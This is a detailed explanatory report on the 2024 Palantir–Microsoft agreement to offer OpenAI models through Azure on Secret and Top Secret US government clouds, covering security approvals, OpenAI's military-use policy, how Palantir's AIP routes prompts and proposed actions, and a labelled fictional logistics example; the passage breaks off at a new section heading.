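# The Palantir–Microsoft agreement to run Azure OpenAI on classified US government clouds

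## How OpenAI's models reached US government clouds before August 2024

On 8 August 2024, Palantir and Microsoft announced that they would sell their software together to US defense and intelligence agencies. Palantir is a Denver data-analysis company that first served intelligence agencies and now works with dozens of government bodies. Its products would run in Microsoft's clouds for the US government, including those for classified work, and would use language models there from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A cloud is computing that a customer rents over a network instead of owning the machines. A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers to what a user types. Palantir's new AI software needs such a model to work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft, Palantir team up to sell AI to U.S. defense, intelligence agencies*.

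Before an agency can put secret data into a system like the one Palantir and Microsoft announced, officials have to approve the cloud, the software in it and the agency's use of both. Neither the announcement nor a full set of approvals shows that an agency has started using the system. Both companies had been collecting approvals for years before 2024, and by then people were already arguing over whether the military should have had access to OpenAI's models at all.

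### Classification levels and security approvals

Under Executive Order 13526, US officials classify information as Secret if they expect its unauthorized disclosure to cause "serious damage" to national security, and as Top Secret if they expect the damage to be "exceptionally grave".

The Defense Department has its own scale for data in clouds, the Impact Level (IL). IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy requires agencies to protect. IL5 covers similar information that needs more protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. IL6, the highest level, covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret work follows other rules. These definitions come from the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which vets cloud services for the department.

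The FedRAMP programme checks commercial cloud services against common lists of security controls for the whole federal government. It introduced the strictest list, FedRAMP High, for the government's most sensitive unclassified data, such as data in health, financial and police systems, where a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm. Meeting this standard does not authorise a service to hold classified data, but DISA uses it as the starting point for IL5 and IL6 and adds its own requirements.

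A provisional authorization is DISA's approval for a cloud service to hold defense data at a given Impact Level. With it, military offices don't each have to run a full approval process, according to Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview*. DISA grants it to a specific service rather than to the company that provides it. A firm that runs its software on another firm's cloud inherits that cloud's security work but still needs an authorization for the software. Microsoft's approvals therefore did not cover Palantir's products, even when they ran on Microsoft's machines. At IL6, the provider must keep the entire infrastructure separate from the rest of its business, though DISA expects an exact or close copy of the commercial version.

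Intelligence agencies work under Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The current text, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, dates from October 2024; a 2015 version was in force during the events below. Under the current text, a government official evaluates each system separately at each classification level and may authorize it, authorize it with conditions, or refuse. Agencies should accept one another's security assessments where they can.

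An authority to operate (ATO) is an official's decision to let a particular system run and accept the risk of running it. In the Defense Department, DISA first authorizes the cloud service. Then an official from the office that wants to use the service judges the risk to that office's data and decides whether to grant an ATO. A vendor can therefore hold a provisional authorization at IL6 without having any customer that is allowed to use the product.

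### Palantir's approvals, 2019 to 2023

The agreement involves four Palantir products. Foundry joins and models an organisation's data. Gotham is for intelligence analysis and military operations. Apollo installs and updates Palantir's software across many environments, including ones with no outside connection. AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects language models to an organisation's data and to the actions the organisation permits.

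The Palantir Federal Cloud Service, which hosts Palantir's software for federal customers, obtained FedRAMP approval at the Moderate baseline and an IL5 authorization in 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services sponsored the FedRAMP application, according to Nelson's *Palantir Technologies Receives FedRAMP Accreditation*. Palantir reached the High baseline later, as ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Receives FedRAMP High Baseline Status for Cloud Services* reports.

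On 10 October 2022, Palantir (2022) announced a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) at Impact Level 6 (IL6), which covers data classified up to Secret, and a new region for Secret work. Only Microsoft and Amazon Web Services already held an IL6 authorization. Palantir did not name the cloud its Secret region ran on.

Palantir's approval on Microsoft's cloud followed on 5 April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Federal Cloud Services Reaches FedRamp Authorization* (2023) confirms. It covered IL4 and IL5 in both commercial Azure and Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for unclassified government work. For Secret data, which requires IL6, Palantir said only that it was "aiming to support IL6 through multi-cloud service integration", in a statement printed in Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Microsoft public sector cloud partnership*. Palantir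 already had a Secret-level service, so it probably wanted to link or extend that service across more than one cloud provider. It gave no date and did not mention Top Secret. As of spring 2023, it had not announced a Secret-level service on Azure.

### Microsoft's route, from a remote connection to an isolated copy

Microsoft had both of its classified clouds running before it offered OpenAI's models to government customers. Azure Government Secret had obtained an IL6 provisional authorization and approval under ICD 503. Microsoft said this cloud had three regions more than 500 miles apart, run by cleared US citizens. Washington Technology's *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'* (2021) reports that the company then announced, on 16 August 2021, an authority to operate for Azure Government Top Secret. Microsoft said that the approval, granted under ICD 503, covered the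 infrastructure and that the cloud opened with more than 60 services. Its regions are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet.

Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI Service, under its own terms, and the models ran only in its commercial cloud. On 7 June 2023, Microsoft opened the service to Azure Government customers, including the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The offer included GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

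The models stayed in Microsoft's commercial cloud. An agency kept its data and its application in Azure Government, and the application sent queries to the model and received answers over Microsoft's private network. Microsoft encrypted this traffic. It said that the queries did not remain in the commercial environment and that government data did not train the OpenAI model. Tech Brew (2023) found the same promise about training in Microsoft's documentation for commercial customers, although a customer could supply data to adjust its own version of a model.

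Microsoft's June 2023 offer connected its government cloud to its commercial cloud, with caveats in the small print. Microsoft recommended that agencies apply for permission to change the data-logging settings so that no logs of their prompts would exist in the commercial cloud, which suggests that the service did keep some logs. Agencies were also to avoid using controlled unclassified information to adjust a model, and to obtain their own authorizations for whatever they built, including an authorization to operate (ATO).

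Such a connection could not be used for secret data. A language model consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and needs software and specialised processors to turn a prompt into an answer. In the 2023 design, all of these were in the commercial cloud, and the government sent its text there. An air-gapped cloud has no connection to outside networks, and an agency could not send Top Secret text to a commercial system anyway. Microsoft therefore needed to install a separate copy of the model inside the isolated network, along with the software and processors to run it. That copy does not change when the commercial one does, so the isolated network gets a newer model only when Microsoft brings one in.

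On 7 May 2024, Microsoft disclosed that it had put a GPT-4 model and its supporting elements into an air-gapped cloud, on a network that only the US government can reach (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The work took 18 months and included an overhaul of an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, told Bloomberg that the team had been unsure how to do it when they began in 2022. A Microsoft executive said no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before.

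Chappell said the model was "static", meaning it could read files but could not learn from them, from what analysts typed, or from the open internet. When a user gives a model like GPT-4 a document, the document shapes the answer but does not change the model's weights. A system that did learn from its users' material could later repeat it to somebody with no right to see it. "You don't want it to learn on the questions that you're asking", Chappell told Manson. His remarks did not address whether the cloud keeps records of prompts or who may read them.

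Chappell also said that the model was "deployed" and "live". The service had gone live the previous Thursday, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Chappell's figure of about 10,000 people was an estimate of how many could theoretically get access. Microsoft has since said that Azure OpenAI had no approval for top secret government workloads until 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. When Palantir and Microsoft announced their agreement, the model had been in the Top Secret cloud for three months but had not yet been approved.

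In 2023, Microsoft said it would preview the service "in Azure Government", its unclassified cloud, in the first quarter of 2024. The Stack wrote that the May deployment appeared to fulfill that promise, but that deployment put GPT-4 in the Top Secret cloud and did not give Azure Government customers a model inside their own cloud.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

For most of this period, OpenAI's usage policies forbade military work. They prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In March 2023, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the military and the spy agencies, talked at a conference about combining the agency's work with "ChatGPT sort of stuff". For *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it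 would enforce the ban in such a case. A spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

A month after that article appeared, Microsoft opened its service to Azure Government, and a part of the Defense Department was among the first in line. The Defense Technical Information Center, which stores government-funded research, planned to experiment with the models. A department spokesperson confirmed the collaboration with Microsoft on the record, in DefenseScoop's *AI models will soon be trained with data from Pentagon’s technical information*. (The headline notwithstanding, the spokesperson described using AI to learn from the research collection, and did not mention training a model on it.)

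That was only a plan. The claim that tests took place came in March 2026, when Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023. Gizmodo relayed the report along with Microsoft's response. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023, under Microsoft's terms of service, but did not say when the Pentagon got it. Unnamed sources alone are weak evidence, but the department's own statement from June 2023 makes the report much more believable. Nothing public shows what the tests involved or how long they lasted.

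Microsoft had given much the same answer about terms two years earlier, when The Intercept published *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). The article described slides that a Microsoft employee had presented at a Defense Department training seminar in Los Angeles in October 2023. Among other uses, the slides suggested having DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, create pictures for training battle management systems, which commanders use to follow a fight and coordinate artillery, air strikes and troops. Microsoft told The Intercept that this was a potential use and that it had not begun any such work. It added that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's usage policies would apply. OpenAI said that it had played no part in the presentation, had sold nothing to the Defense Department, and had no partnerships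 with defense agencies for the use of ChatGPT or its programming interface.

Both companies' statements can be true, because OpenAI could say it had no military customers while Microsoft offered the same models to military customers. OpenAI said it would respond to a breach by demanding changes or closing the offender's account, but an agency on Azure had its account with Microsoft. Gizmodo called the arrangement a workaround in its headline, while Microsoft's view was that the ban did not govern its sales. In their answers, neither company addressed whether OpenAI could have stopped such a sale under its contract with Microsoft, which would decide the matter.

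OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy on 10 January 2024, in a rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. The policy still forbade customers to use its services to harm people or to "develop or use weapons". In The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new text put compliance with the law ahead of safety, since much warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording left OpenAI room to supply the command systems around a weapon while denying any involvement with the weapon itself. The deletion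 changed little on paper for agencies that bought through Azure, because Microsoft maintained that its own policies applied there.

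## What Palantir and Microsoft agreed in August 2024 and how the combined system works

Palantir and Microsoft announced their agreement in a joint press release but did not publish a contract. According to the version on Microsoft's website, Palantir would deploy Foundry, Gotham, Apollo and AIP in Azure Government, Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret. It would also be "an early adopter" of Azure OpenAI Service in the Secret and Top Secret clouds, so that AIP could use GPT-4 and other OpenAI models there. The companies expected defense and intelligence staff to use the combination for tasks including logistics, contracting, prioritization and action planning.

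All of this depended on government agencies finishing their authorization and accreditation, so for the classified clouds the companies were announcing a plan. At IL5, Palantir already had permission to run its federal cloud service, including all four products, on Azure. FedScoop wrote that the service "will also be authorized" at that level, which made an existing approval look like a result of the new deal. Agencies could sign up for "bootcamps" to try the technology, but the companies did not say which cloud these would use or whether agencies could bring real data.

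The companies did not disclose a price, start date or customer. The legal notice at the foot of the release refers to "the amount and the terms of the contract" and to a customer who might end it, but the release describes no such contract. Palantir probably reused the notice from its announcements of contract awards. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Palantir Aim to Sell AI to US Defense, Spy Agencies* (2024) accurately called the deal "a bid to sell". TechRadar's headline, *Microsoft and Palantir announce major AI deal with US military*, wrongly presents the military as a party to the agreement rather than a prospective buyer.

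The companies addressed limits on use only in general terms, referring to "responsible privacy standards and ethical AI practices". Their examples sound like office work, but the package included Gotham, which Reuters' *Palantir to deploy AI products on Microsoft Azure for U.S. government agencies* (2024) described as software that helps locate targets on battlefields. The companies did not rule out using the models to locate targets or for any other purpose.

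### The claim to be first

In the release, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called the company "the first industry partner to deploy Microsoft Azure OpenAI Service in classified environments". Microsoft had put GPT-4 in its own Top Secret cloud three months earlier, as Meyer (2024) pointed out the same day in *Microsoft's new alliance and Anduril's sky-high $14 billion valuation*. It had used Azure OpenAI Service to do this, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), so the service was already on a classified network. Sankar's claim can still be true if "industry partner" means an outside company that builds its own product on Microsoft's service, because Palantir would be the first company other than Microsoft to connect its software to the model.

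Even on that reading, the claim is hard to check because Sankar's words could describe something Palantir had done or was about to do. Reuters put the claim in the future tense, which fits better with the accreditation condition. Eight months later, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) called Palantir "one of the early adopters" and did not repeat the word "first". Sankar probably meant that Palantir was the first outside company to sign up.

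### How a request travels through the system

The two companies' public documentation mostly covers commercial and unclassified government deployments, and both companies have revised it since 2024. It gives a fairly complete account of how a user's question can lead to a change in the data.

An organisation first brings its data, such as stock databases, sensor feeds and documents, into Palantir Foundry. Much of it arrives as tables, which developers then map to the Ontology, Palantir's model of the organisation as objects, links and actions. A row in a stock table might become an object representing a depot, with its address and capacity as properties, and a link might record which engines the depot holds. According to Palantir's *Introductory concepts*, actions define how people may change the objects.

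Palantir's *The Ontology system* compares objects to nouns and actions to verbs. An action can be a small correction or a long series of updates that the software writes back to other systems, such as the one that issues purchase orders. A change in the Ontology can therefore lead to the movement of physical goods. Palantir's military example joins information on the readiness of forces in the field with the processes behind reconnaissance and target selection.

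AIP runs when a person asks a question or when a change in the data triggers an automation. Developers can build these automations in AIP Logic, a tool that needs little or no programming. The tool gathers the relevant objects and puts them into the prompt. The language model works from what AIP sends it and what it learned in training, without unrestricted access to the database.

AIP may send only what permissions allow. An AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions, gets its permissions from either a human user or a defined project. Palantir says permissions can be set for individual rows and columns of a table. An organisation can also set separate permissions for viewing and acting, for instance by letting an analyst simulate a reallocation of stock but not trigger a purchase order. Administrators choose which families of models to switch on and which groups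 of users may use AIP at all, according to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*.

AIP then sends the prompt to an endpoint, which is an address where a cloud accepts requests for a particular model. Microsoft now offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft Foundry, which is separate from Palantir Foundry. Microsoft runs the models on its own machines and says they do not interact with ChatGPT or any other OpenAI service. Filters check the prompt and the answer for harmful content, and the model does not store either one.

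It is less clear what else keeps a copy of prompts and answers. Palantir says in *AIP security and privacy* that outside hosts discard them immediately and that none of the hosts' staff can read them. Under Microsoft's standard terms, however, software checks for signs of misuse, and authorized employees may read stored prompts and answers that it has flagged. Customers can apply to have this storage and human review switched off. Palantir has presumably obtained that exemption, since it says it secures "technical and contractual guarantees" before it adds a model, but it does not mention one in that document.

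The model may return an answer for the user to read, or it may propose a change to the Ontology. The customer's settings determine whether an automation applies the change by itself or holds it as a proposal. Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* explains that a reviewer can read why a proposal arose and inspect a log of the model's decision process, and that the system makes the change once the reviewer accepts. Agents that users talk to have a similar setting, according to a reply in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a thread on Palantir's user forum. In "Manual" mode, the agent fills in the details of an action and the user can correct them before confirming, while in "Automatic" mode the agent carries out the action without waiting for confirmation.

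Palantir recommends review for any consequential or ambiguous action, and warns that without it a wrong proposal "could update operational data at scale". But this is only advice, and customers can choose not to require human approval.

AIP also logs every action by a person or an agent and lets administrators trace a chain of automated steps, according to Palantir's *AIP architecture*.

### What probably differs on a classified network

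Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) confirms that prompts, answers and the customer's data stay inside the Top Secret cloud, and that OpenAI cannot access them. AIP must therefore be calling the copy of the model in that cloud, and it presumably does the same in the Secret cloud.

As of November 2026, Palantir's list of supported models had columns for unclassified government work up to IL5 but none for IL6 or Top Secret, so it did not show which OpenAI models AIP offers on Secret and Top Secret networks. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, were listed as available through Azure at IL4 and IL5. Permissions, proposals and logs probably work on classified networks much as they do elsewhere, because Palantir said it would deploy the same products, but it also notes that AIP's features may differ between customers.

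Responsibility for detecting misuse seems to shift towards the government. In Azure Government, the unclassified cloud, Microsoft leaves the content filters on by default but does not enable all of its misuse monitoring, and it makes customers responsible for detecting use that breaks its terms. An agency on a classified network probably has at least as much responsibility, since fewer Microsoft employees could look at its prompts.

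Press accounts from May 2024 disagree on whether agencies could train the Top Secret model. Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024) reported that users would not be able to, because of the air gap. But Microsoft's Chappell told DefenseScoop that "they can fine tune it", which means training an adjusted version on chosen examples. Microsoft's later explanation fits both accounts fairly well: the model stays static in ordinary use, but a customer may decide to fine-tune one on its own data. (An air gap alone would not prevent that, provided the data and the processors were inside.)

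Palantir uses Apollo to deliver new software to isolated networks. On ordinary networks, Palantir's developers publish releases to channels such as "stable", and the people who run each environment subscribe to a channel and set when they will accept changes, according to Palantir's *Introduction*. An isolated network cannot fetch these releases. In the procedure Palantir (2023) described for its own IL6 service, a developer fixes the code, and Apollo scans the new release for known vulnerabilities and prepares an export. Operations staff then transfer the export under IL6 security rules, and Apollo installs it on the isolated network without further help. A central team approves configuration changes, and Apollo keeps a history of who approved what.

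Palantir wrote that account 14 months before the agreement, and it describes a Secret-level service on a cloud that Palantir did not name. Palantir very likely uses much the same method on Azure, since it built Apollo for networks like these.

Agencies get Palantir's software through Apollo and new OpenAI models through Microsoft. Microsoft announced GPT-5.2 for both classified clouds in January 2026, according to its *Azure Government* blog. If an agency switches to a newer model, AIP's answers may change even though Palantir's software has not. Developers can use Palantir's testing tool, AIP Evals, to run the same test cases on different models and compare the results, but this helps only if the agency has written good test cases.

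### An invented example: rerouting fuel pumps

The following case is fictional. An army repair base has eight trucks waiting for fuel pumps, and the shipment with the pumps will be nine days late. The army's Ontology has objects for parts, depots, shipments and repair jobs. A logistics officer has set up an automation that starts whenever a shipment runs late. It is allowed to propose only one action, "transfer stock", which has blanks for the part, the quantity, the sending depot and the receiving base.

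AIP sends the model the delay notice, the eight repair jobs and the pump stocks at the depots that the automation has permission to read. Depot North has 12 pumps and is two days away by road, while Depot East has 30 and is six days away. The model receives nothing about a third depot, whose stocks are restricted. It proposes moving eight pumps from North. It cannot order new pumps or change a repair job, because the officer gave it only the one action. The officer reads and accepts the proposal, and the system sends a transfer order to the depot.

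Suppose the model had written 80 pumps instead of eight. A rule in the action could reject the request because North has only 12, but a developer would have had to think of that rule beforehand. A pump for the wrong type of truck is harder to catch. Software can check the fit only if the Ontology links each pump to the trucks that take it. Otherwise the officer has to notice the error, perhaps from one digit in a part number. Microsoft's content filters would not catch the wrong part number because they screen for harmful content.

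Other mistakes could get past both the software and the officer. North's stock record might be a week old and the pumps already gone. The model, the rule and the officer would all use the same wrong figure, and the army would discover the mistake when the truck returned without the pumps. Or North might have promised its pumps to an operation that the access controls, working as intended, hide from both the automation and the officer. The officer would then approve a transfer that left another unit short. The logs would help investigators reconstruct either failure.

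Palantir shows an open proposal for only 24 hours, and only to the user who created the automation. If the shipment is delayed on Friday evening and the officer is away until Monday, the proposal will no longer be visible and the trucks will still be waiting. The army could avoid this by letting the automation transfer stock without review, but then a storm that delayed 200 shipments could trigger 200 transfers, and a flaw in the prompt might affect all of them before anyone checked.

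## Security approvals and government customers after the announcement

An army command that wants to use AIP with an OpenAI model on Secret data needs approvals for Microsoft's cloud, Azure OpenAI Service within that cloud, Palantir's platform, and the command's own system, with its particular users, data and connections. Microsoft and Palantir can obtain the approvals for their products in advance, but only a government official can approve the command's system.

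### What one approval can take from another

A cloud's approval covers its buildings, machines, networks and staff. Azure OpenAI Service runs on those machines, so its reviewers do not have to inspect the buildings again. According to Microsoft, DISA added the service to Azure Government's existing authorization at IL4 and IL5. Palantir's platform can rely on the same approval work if it runs on Azure. Approving each product separately does not establish that the connection carrying prompts between them is safe.

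That judgement falls to the agency's authorizing official. Under DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024), the official should reuse as much of the existing evidence as possible. The official reads the test results and the plans for fixing known weaknesses, checks whether the tests covered the agency's own set-up, and can order more tests. If the risk is acceptable, the official grants an ATO, perhaps with conditions, or permits only testing. A product that a company calls "deployed" may therefore still be in testing, as GPT-4 was in the Top Secret cloud in 2024.

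To get a provisional authorization, a vendor also needs a defense office to sponsor the request and lend at least two analysts to the review. An independent assessor tests the service, a team led by DISA checks the results, and a DISA official signs the authorization. If this sponsorship rule applied in 2022, some defense office wanted Palantir's service for Secret work by then. That was almost two years before the agreement with Microsoft, so it isn't evidence of demand for Azure OpenAI.

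DISA's reviewers look at matters such as data flows, remote access and unpatched software. They do not check whether a model gives accurate answers, so an agency would have to test that itself.

### Azure OpenAI Service gets Top Secret approval before Secret

On 12 August 2024, four days after the agreement, Microsoft announced in *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (Phillips, 2024) that Azure OpenAI Service had FedRAMP High approval in Azure Government. An editor's note of 3 September added approval at IL4 and IL5. The approval included GPT-4o, a model that handles images and audio as well as text. Agencies could now use the service "within their Azure Government tenant", which suggests that they no longer had to send queries to the commercial cloud as in 2023.

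Microsoft's later summary dates the FedRAMP approval to September 2024 as well. This is probably a mistake, because the original post is from August and the note about IL4 and IL5 is from September.

Microsoft announced the Top Secret approval next. On 16 January 2025, it said that 26 more products in Azure Government Top Secret could operate under ICD 503, including Azure OpenAI Service, again with GPT-4o. Microsoft had put GPT-4 in that cloud for testing about eight months earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*.

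DISA authorized the service at IL6, for Secret data, in early February 2025. Microsoft did not announce this until 16 April, when Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* also reported it. The approvals can come in either order because DISA decides on IL6, while the intelligence agencies use a separate process, ICD 503. Microsoft had also put its model in the Top Secret cloud first.

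A year later, on 15 January 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026) covered both classified clouds and presented GPT-5.2 as a model for planning and multi-step reasoning. Microsoft said that customers across the government, none of whom it named, had asked for faster access to such models and had influenced the release date. The post is fair evidence that agencies were using, or at least wanted to use, OpenAI's models in the classified clouds, but they could have done so through any software, including their own.

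For a while, the classified clouds had a newer model, GPT-5.2, than Azure Government, the unclassified cloud. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation for Azure Government listed GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, but not GPT-5.2. Azure Government had overtaken the classified clouds by September, when its customers could use three versions of GPT-5.6 called Sol, Terra and Luna, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*. For the Secret and Top Secret clouds, a roadmap that the research firm Directions on Microsoft updated on 9 August 2026 still listed GPT-5.2. Microsoft may have added a newer model since then without announcing it.

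### IL6 does not mean Top Secret

IL6 covers information only up to Secret, but writers often treat it as a Top Secret approval. ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Added to DOD IL6 Accredited List of Cloud Services* linked Palantir's 2022 authorization to "Top Secret defense and national security missions". An online handbook called *Platform Guide* makes the same mistake when it places the Microsoft agreement in "Azure Government Top Secret (IL6)". The joint press release may have led to this mistake by referring to the "Azure Government Secret (DoD Impact Level 6) and Top Secret clouds", where the parenthesis follows "Secret" but can be misread as applying to both.

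Microsoft's overview of the three clouds lists IL6 approval only for Azure Government Secret. The Secret and Top Secret clouds both have approvals under ICD 503. The Top Secret cloud also has an approval for special access programmes, which limit information to people on a list.

For Palantir, this mistake hides a gap: no public document shows an approval for its platform at Top Secret in Microsoft's cloud.

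### Palantir's approvals do not name a classified Azure cloud

In December 2024, Palantir announced FedRAMP High authorization for its whole product range, including Foundry, Gotham, Apollo and AIP. *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, the official FedRAMP listing for the supporting services, dates the certification to 19 November 2024 and lists six authorizations and 23 reuses. Agencies have clearly built on this approval, but for unclassified work, and the totals do not show which systems run on Azure or call an OpenAI model.

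On 12 February 2026, Palantir announced that DISA had extended the company's IL5 and IL6 authorizations to customers' own hardware. The extension, called PFCS Forward, covers anything from a large data centre to a small machine "in the back of a vehicle". Customers inherit a security package, so they do not have to repeat the documentation and testing of Palantir's software at each site. They still need an ATO, though Palantir expects them to get it much faster.

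This made Palantir's software easier to adopt on Secret networks, but Azure OpenAI did not come with it. A machine in a vehicle is not part of an Azure cloud, so AIP would have to connect to one or use a different model to work there.

The public register on the DoD Cyber Exchange, a Defense Department website, lists cloud services that have an authorization or permission to test. Palantir has one entry at IL5 and one at IL6, and neither names the cloud it runs on. Microsoft's Azure services at IL6 have separate entries. Palantir's IL6 entry shows the date 5 September 2025, probably an expiry date. DISA has presumably renewed the authorization, since Palantir called it "existing" five months later. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Cyber Exchange Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* (2025) has the same two Palantir entries and doesn't name a host for either.

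In April 2023 Palantir was only aiming for Secret-level work on Azure, and no later document confirms that it achieved this. Its disclosures about its Secret service suggest that it uses Amazon's cloud instead. In April 2025 Palantir said its Secret-level (IL6) environment hosts Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, with the help of two Amazon cloud services. That does not rule out a second Secret environment on Azure.

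Palantir's list of models stops at IL5 and leaves out classified work, so it does not show whether OpenAI's models are available on Secret networks. The list shows no IL6 availability even for Claude, which Palantir says it hosts at that level.

The table sets out what was public about each cloud in December 2026.

| | Azure Government | Azure Government Secret | Azure Government Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
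| Main approvals of the cloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | IL6, ICD 503 | ICD 503 |
| Approval of Azure OpenAI Service | August to September 2024 | Early February 2025 | Announced January 2025 |
| Approval of Palantir's platform on this cloud | IL4 and IL5, April 2023 | Palantir has IL6, but its host cloud is not public | None public |
| Newest OpenAI models known to be there | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |

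### No named customer

By December 2026, neither Palantir nor Microsoft had publicly named a defense or intelligence agency that used Palantir's software with Azure OpenAI Service in a classified Azure cloud, and no agency had identified itself as a user.

In its April 2025 post, Microsoft gave more detail about its work with Scale AI, a data and software company, than about Palantir. The two companies were developing tools to summarise large amounts of information and draft operations plans for US Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The work was under a contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. In the next item of the same list, Microsoft described Palantir as an early adopter but named no command or contract.

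No source places both Palantir's platform and Azure OpenAI Service in a classified Azure cloud, which would be needed to identify a customer of this agreement. A report that an agency uses Palantir with an OpenAI model would not be enough. At IL4 and IL5, Palantir offers GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra through Amazon as well as Azure. It also runs GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for others to download, on its own servers. An agency in the Top Secret cloud can run open-source models there with Azure Machine Learning, which Microsoft got approved on the same day as Azure OpenAI Service.

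### Palantir's wider business with the Pentagon

On 31 July 2025, the U.S. Army announced an agreement with Palantir that merged 75 contracts into one (U.S. Army, 2025, *U.S. Army Awards Enterprise Service Agreement*). The agreement can be worth up to $10 billion over a decade, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. It is a framework for buying software, so its size does not show which cloud or model any unit uses.

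In a memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir", Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department's acquisition chief and comptroller to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services" through March 2027 and to look for further money through the end of 2028. Feinberg justified the funding by saying that Palantir's work was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining munitions and the vehicles that deliver them. Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that Feinberg did not specify any products.

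The press called this a no-bid award, a contract made without competing offers. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, pointed out that the memo lacks the justification such a purchase requires. But The Next Web correctly added that an instruction to find money is not yet an award. It also called the memo a draft, but Vincent wrote that Feinberg issued it on 4 August 2026. A department official told Vincent that such memos were "standard practice" and went to many suppliers, but declined to give examples of others.

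The memo gives no basis for connecting the tracking of late munitions to the logistics work that Palantir and Microsoft advertised in 2024, although the two are similar. Much of the tracking could run on unclassified networks, and it might not need a language model. The memo is better evidence of how readily the Pentagon now turns to Palantir. Since 2024 the company has received $3.2 billion in federal contract commitments, about half of it without competition, according to figures that The Next Web took from Washington Technology.

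Security approvals do not entitle Palantir to contracts, even from the agreement's intended customers. In May 2026 it was fighting the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with intelligence on foreign forces, for the chance to bid on a new data analytics system. In a formal protest obtained by Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), Palantir argued that the agency was breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. The agency apparently preferred to have a system built for it.

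### How much secrecy explains

The lack of a named customer at Top Secret is very weak evidence that none exists, because a customer could easily be kept secret. Vincent noted that much of the information about Palantir's prices and military work is reportedly classified, and an intelligence agency has little reason to tell outsiders which software its analysts use. Even the details of Azure's Top Secret approvals are available only from a Microsoft account representative, according to Microsoft's *Azure services in FedRAMP audit scope*.

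Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of a known approval at Secret level, because DISA publishes the names of services with an IL6 authorization, and Palantir and Microsoft have both announced such authorizations when they obtained them. If DISA had approved Palantir's platform on Azure's Secret cloud, Palantir would have had a good commercial reason to mention it. The absence of any public mention is only weak evidence against such an approval, though, because DISA could have added Azure to Palantir's existing authorization without changing the entry in the register.

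Some agency has probably at least tested the combination, though this is a guess from circumstances. Palantir signed up early, Azure OpenAI Service has had approval in both classified clouds since February 2025, and Microsoft reported enough demand there to speed up a new model. But the silence may also have a commercial explanation. An office that already had Palantir's software on a Secret network could use Claude through Amazon's services and might have seen no need to add Microsoft's.

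## New suppliers and the dispute over military use, 2025 to 2026

In November 2024, three months after the agreement with Microsoft, Palantir announced that it would offer Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks through AIP. OpenAI's models were still available on those networks only through Azure, because Microsoft had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's API, the interface that programs such as AIP use to send prompts to a model.

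This exclusivity ended for national security customers on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft. OpenAI could now offer its API to these customers "regardless of the cloud provider", while Azure kept its exclusivity for other customers. In April 2026, OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products on any cloud.

The new terms only gave OpenAI permission to sell. Another cloud company would still have to put an authorized copy of the model inside an isolated network, as Microsoft had done.

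### The Maven Smart System ran on Claude

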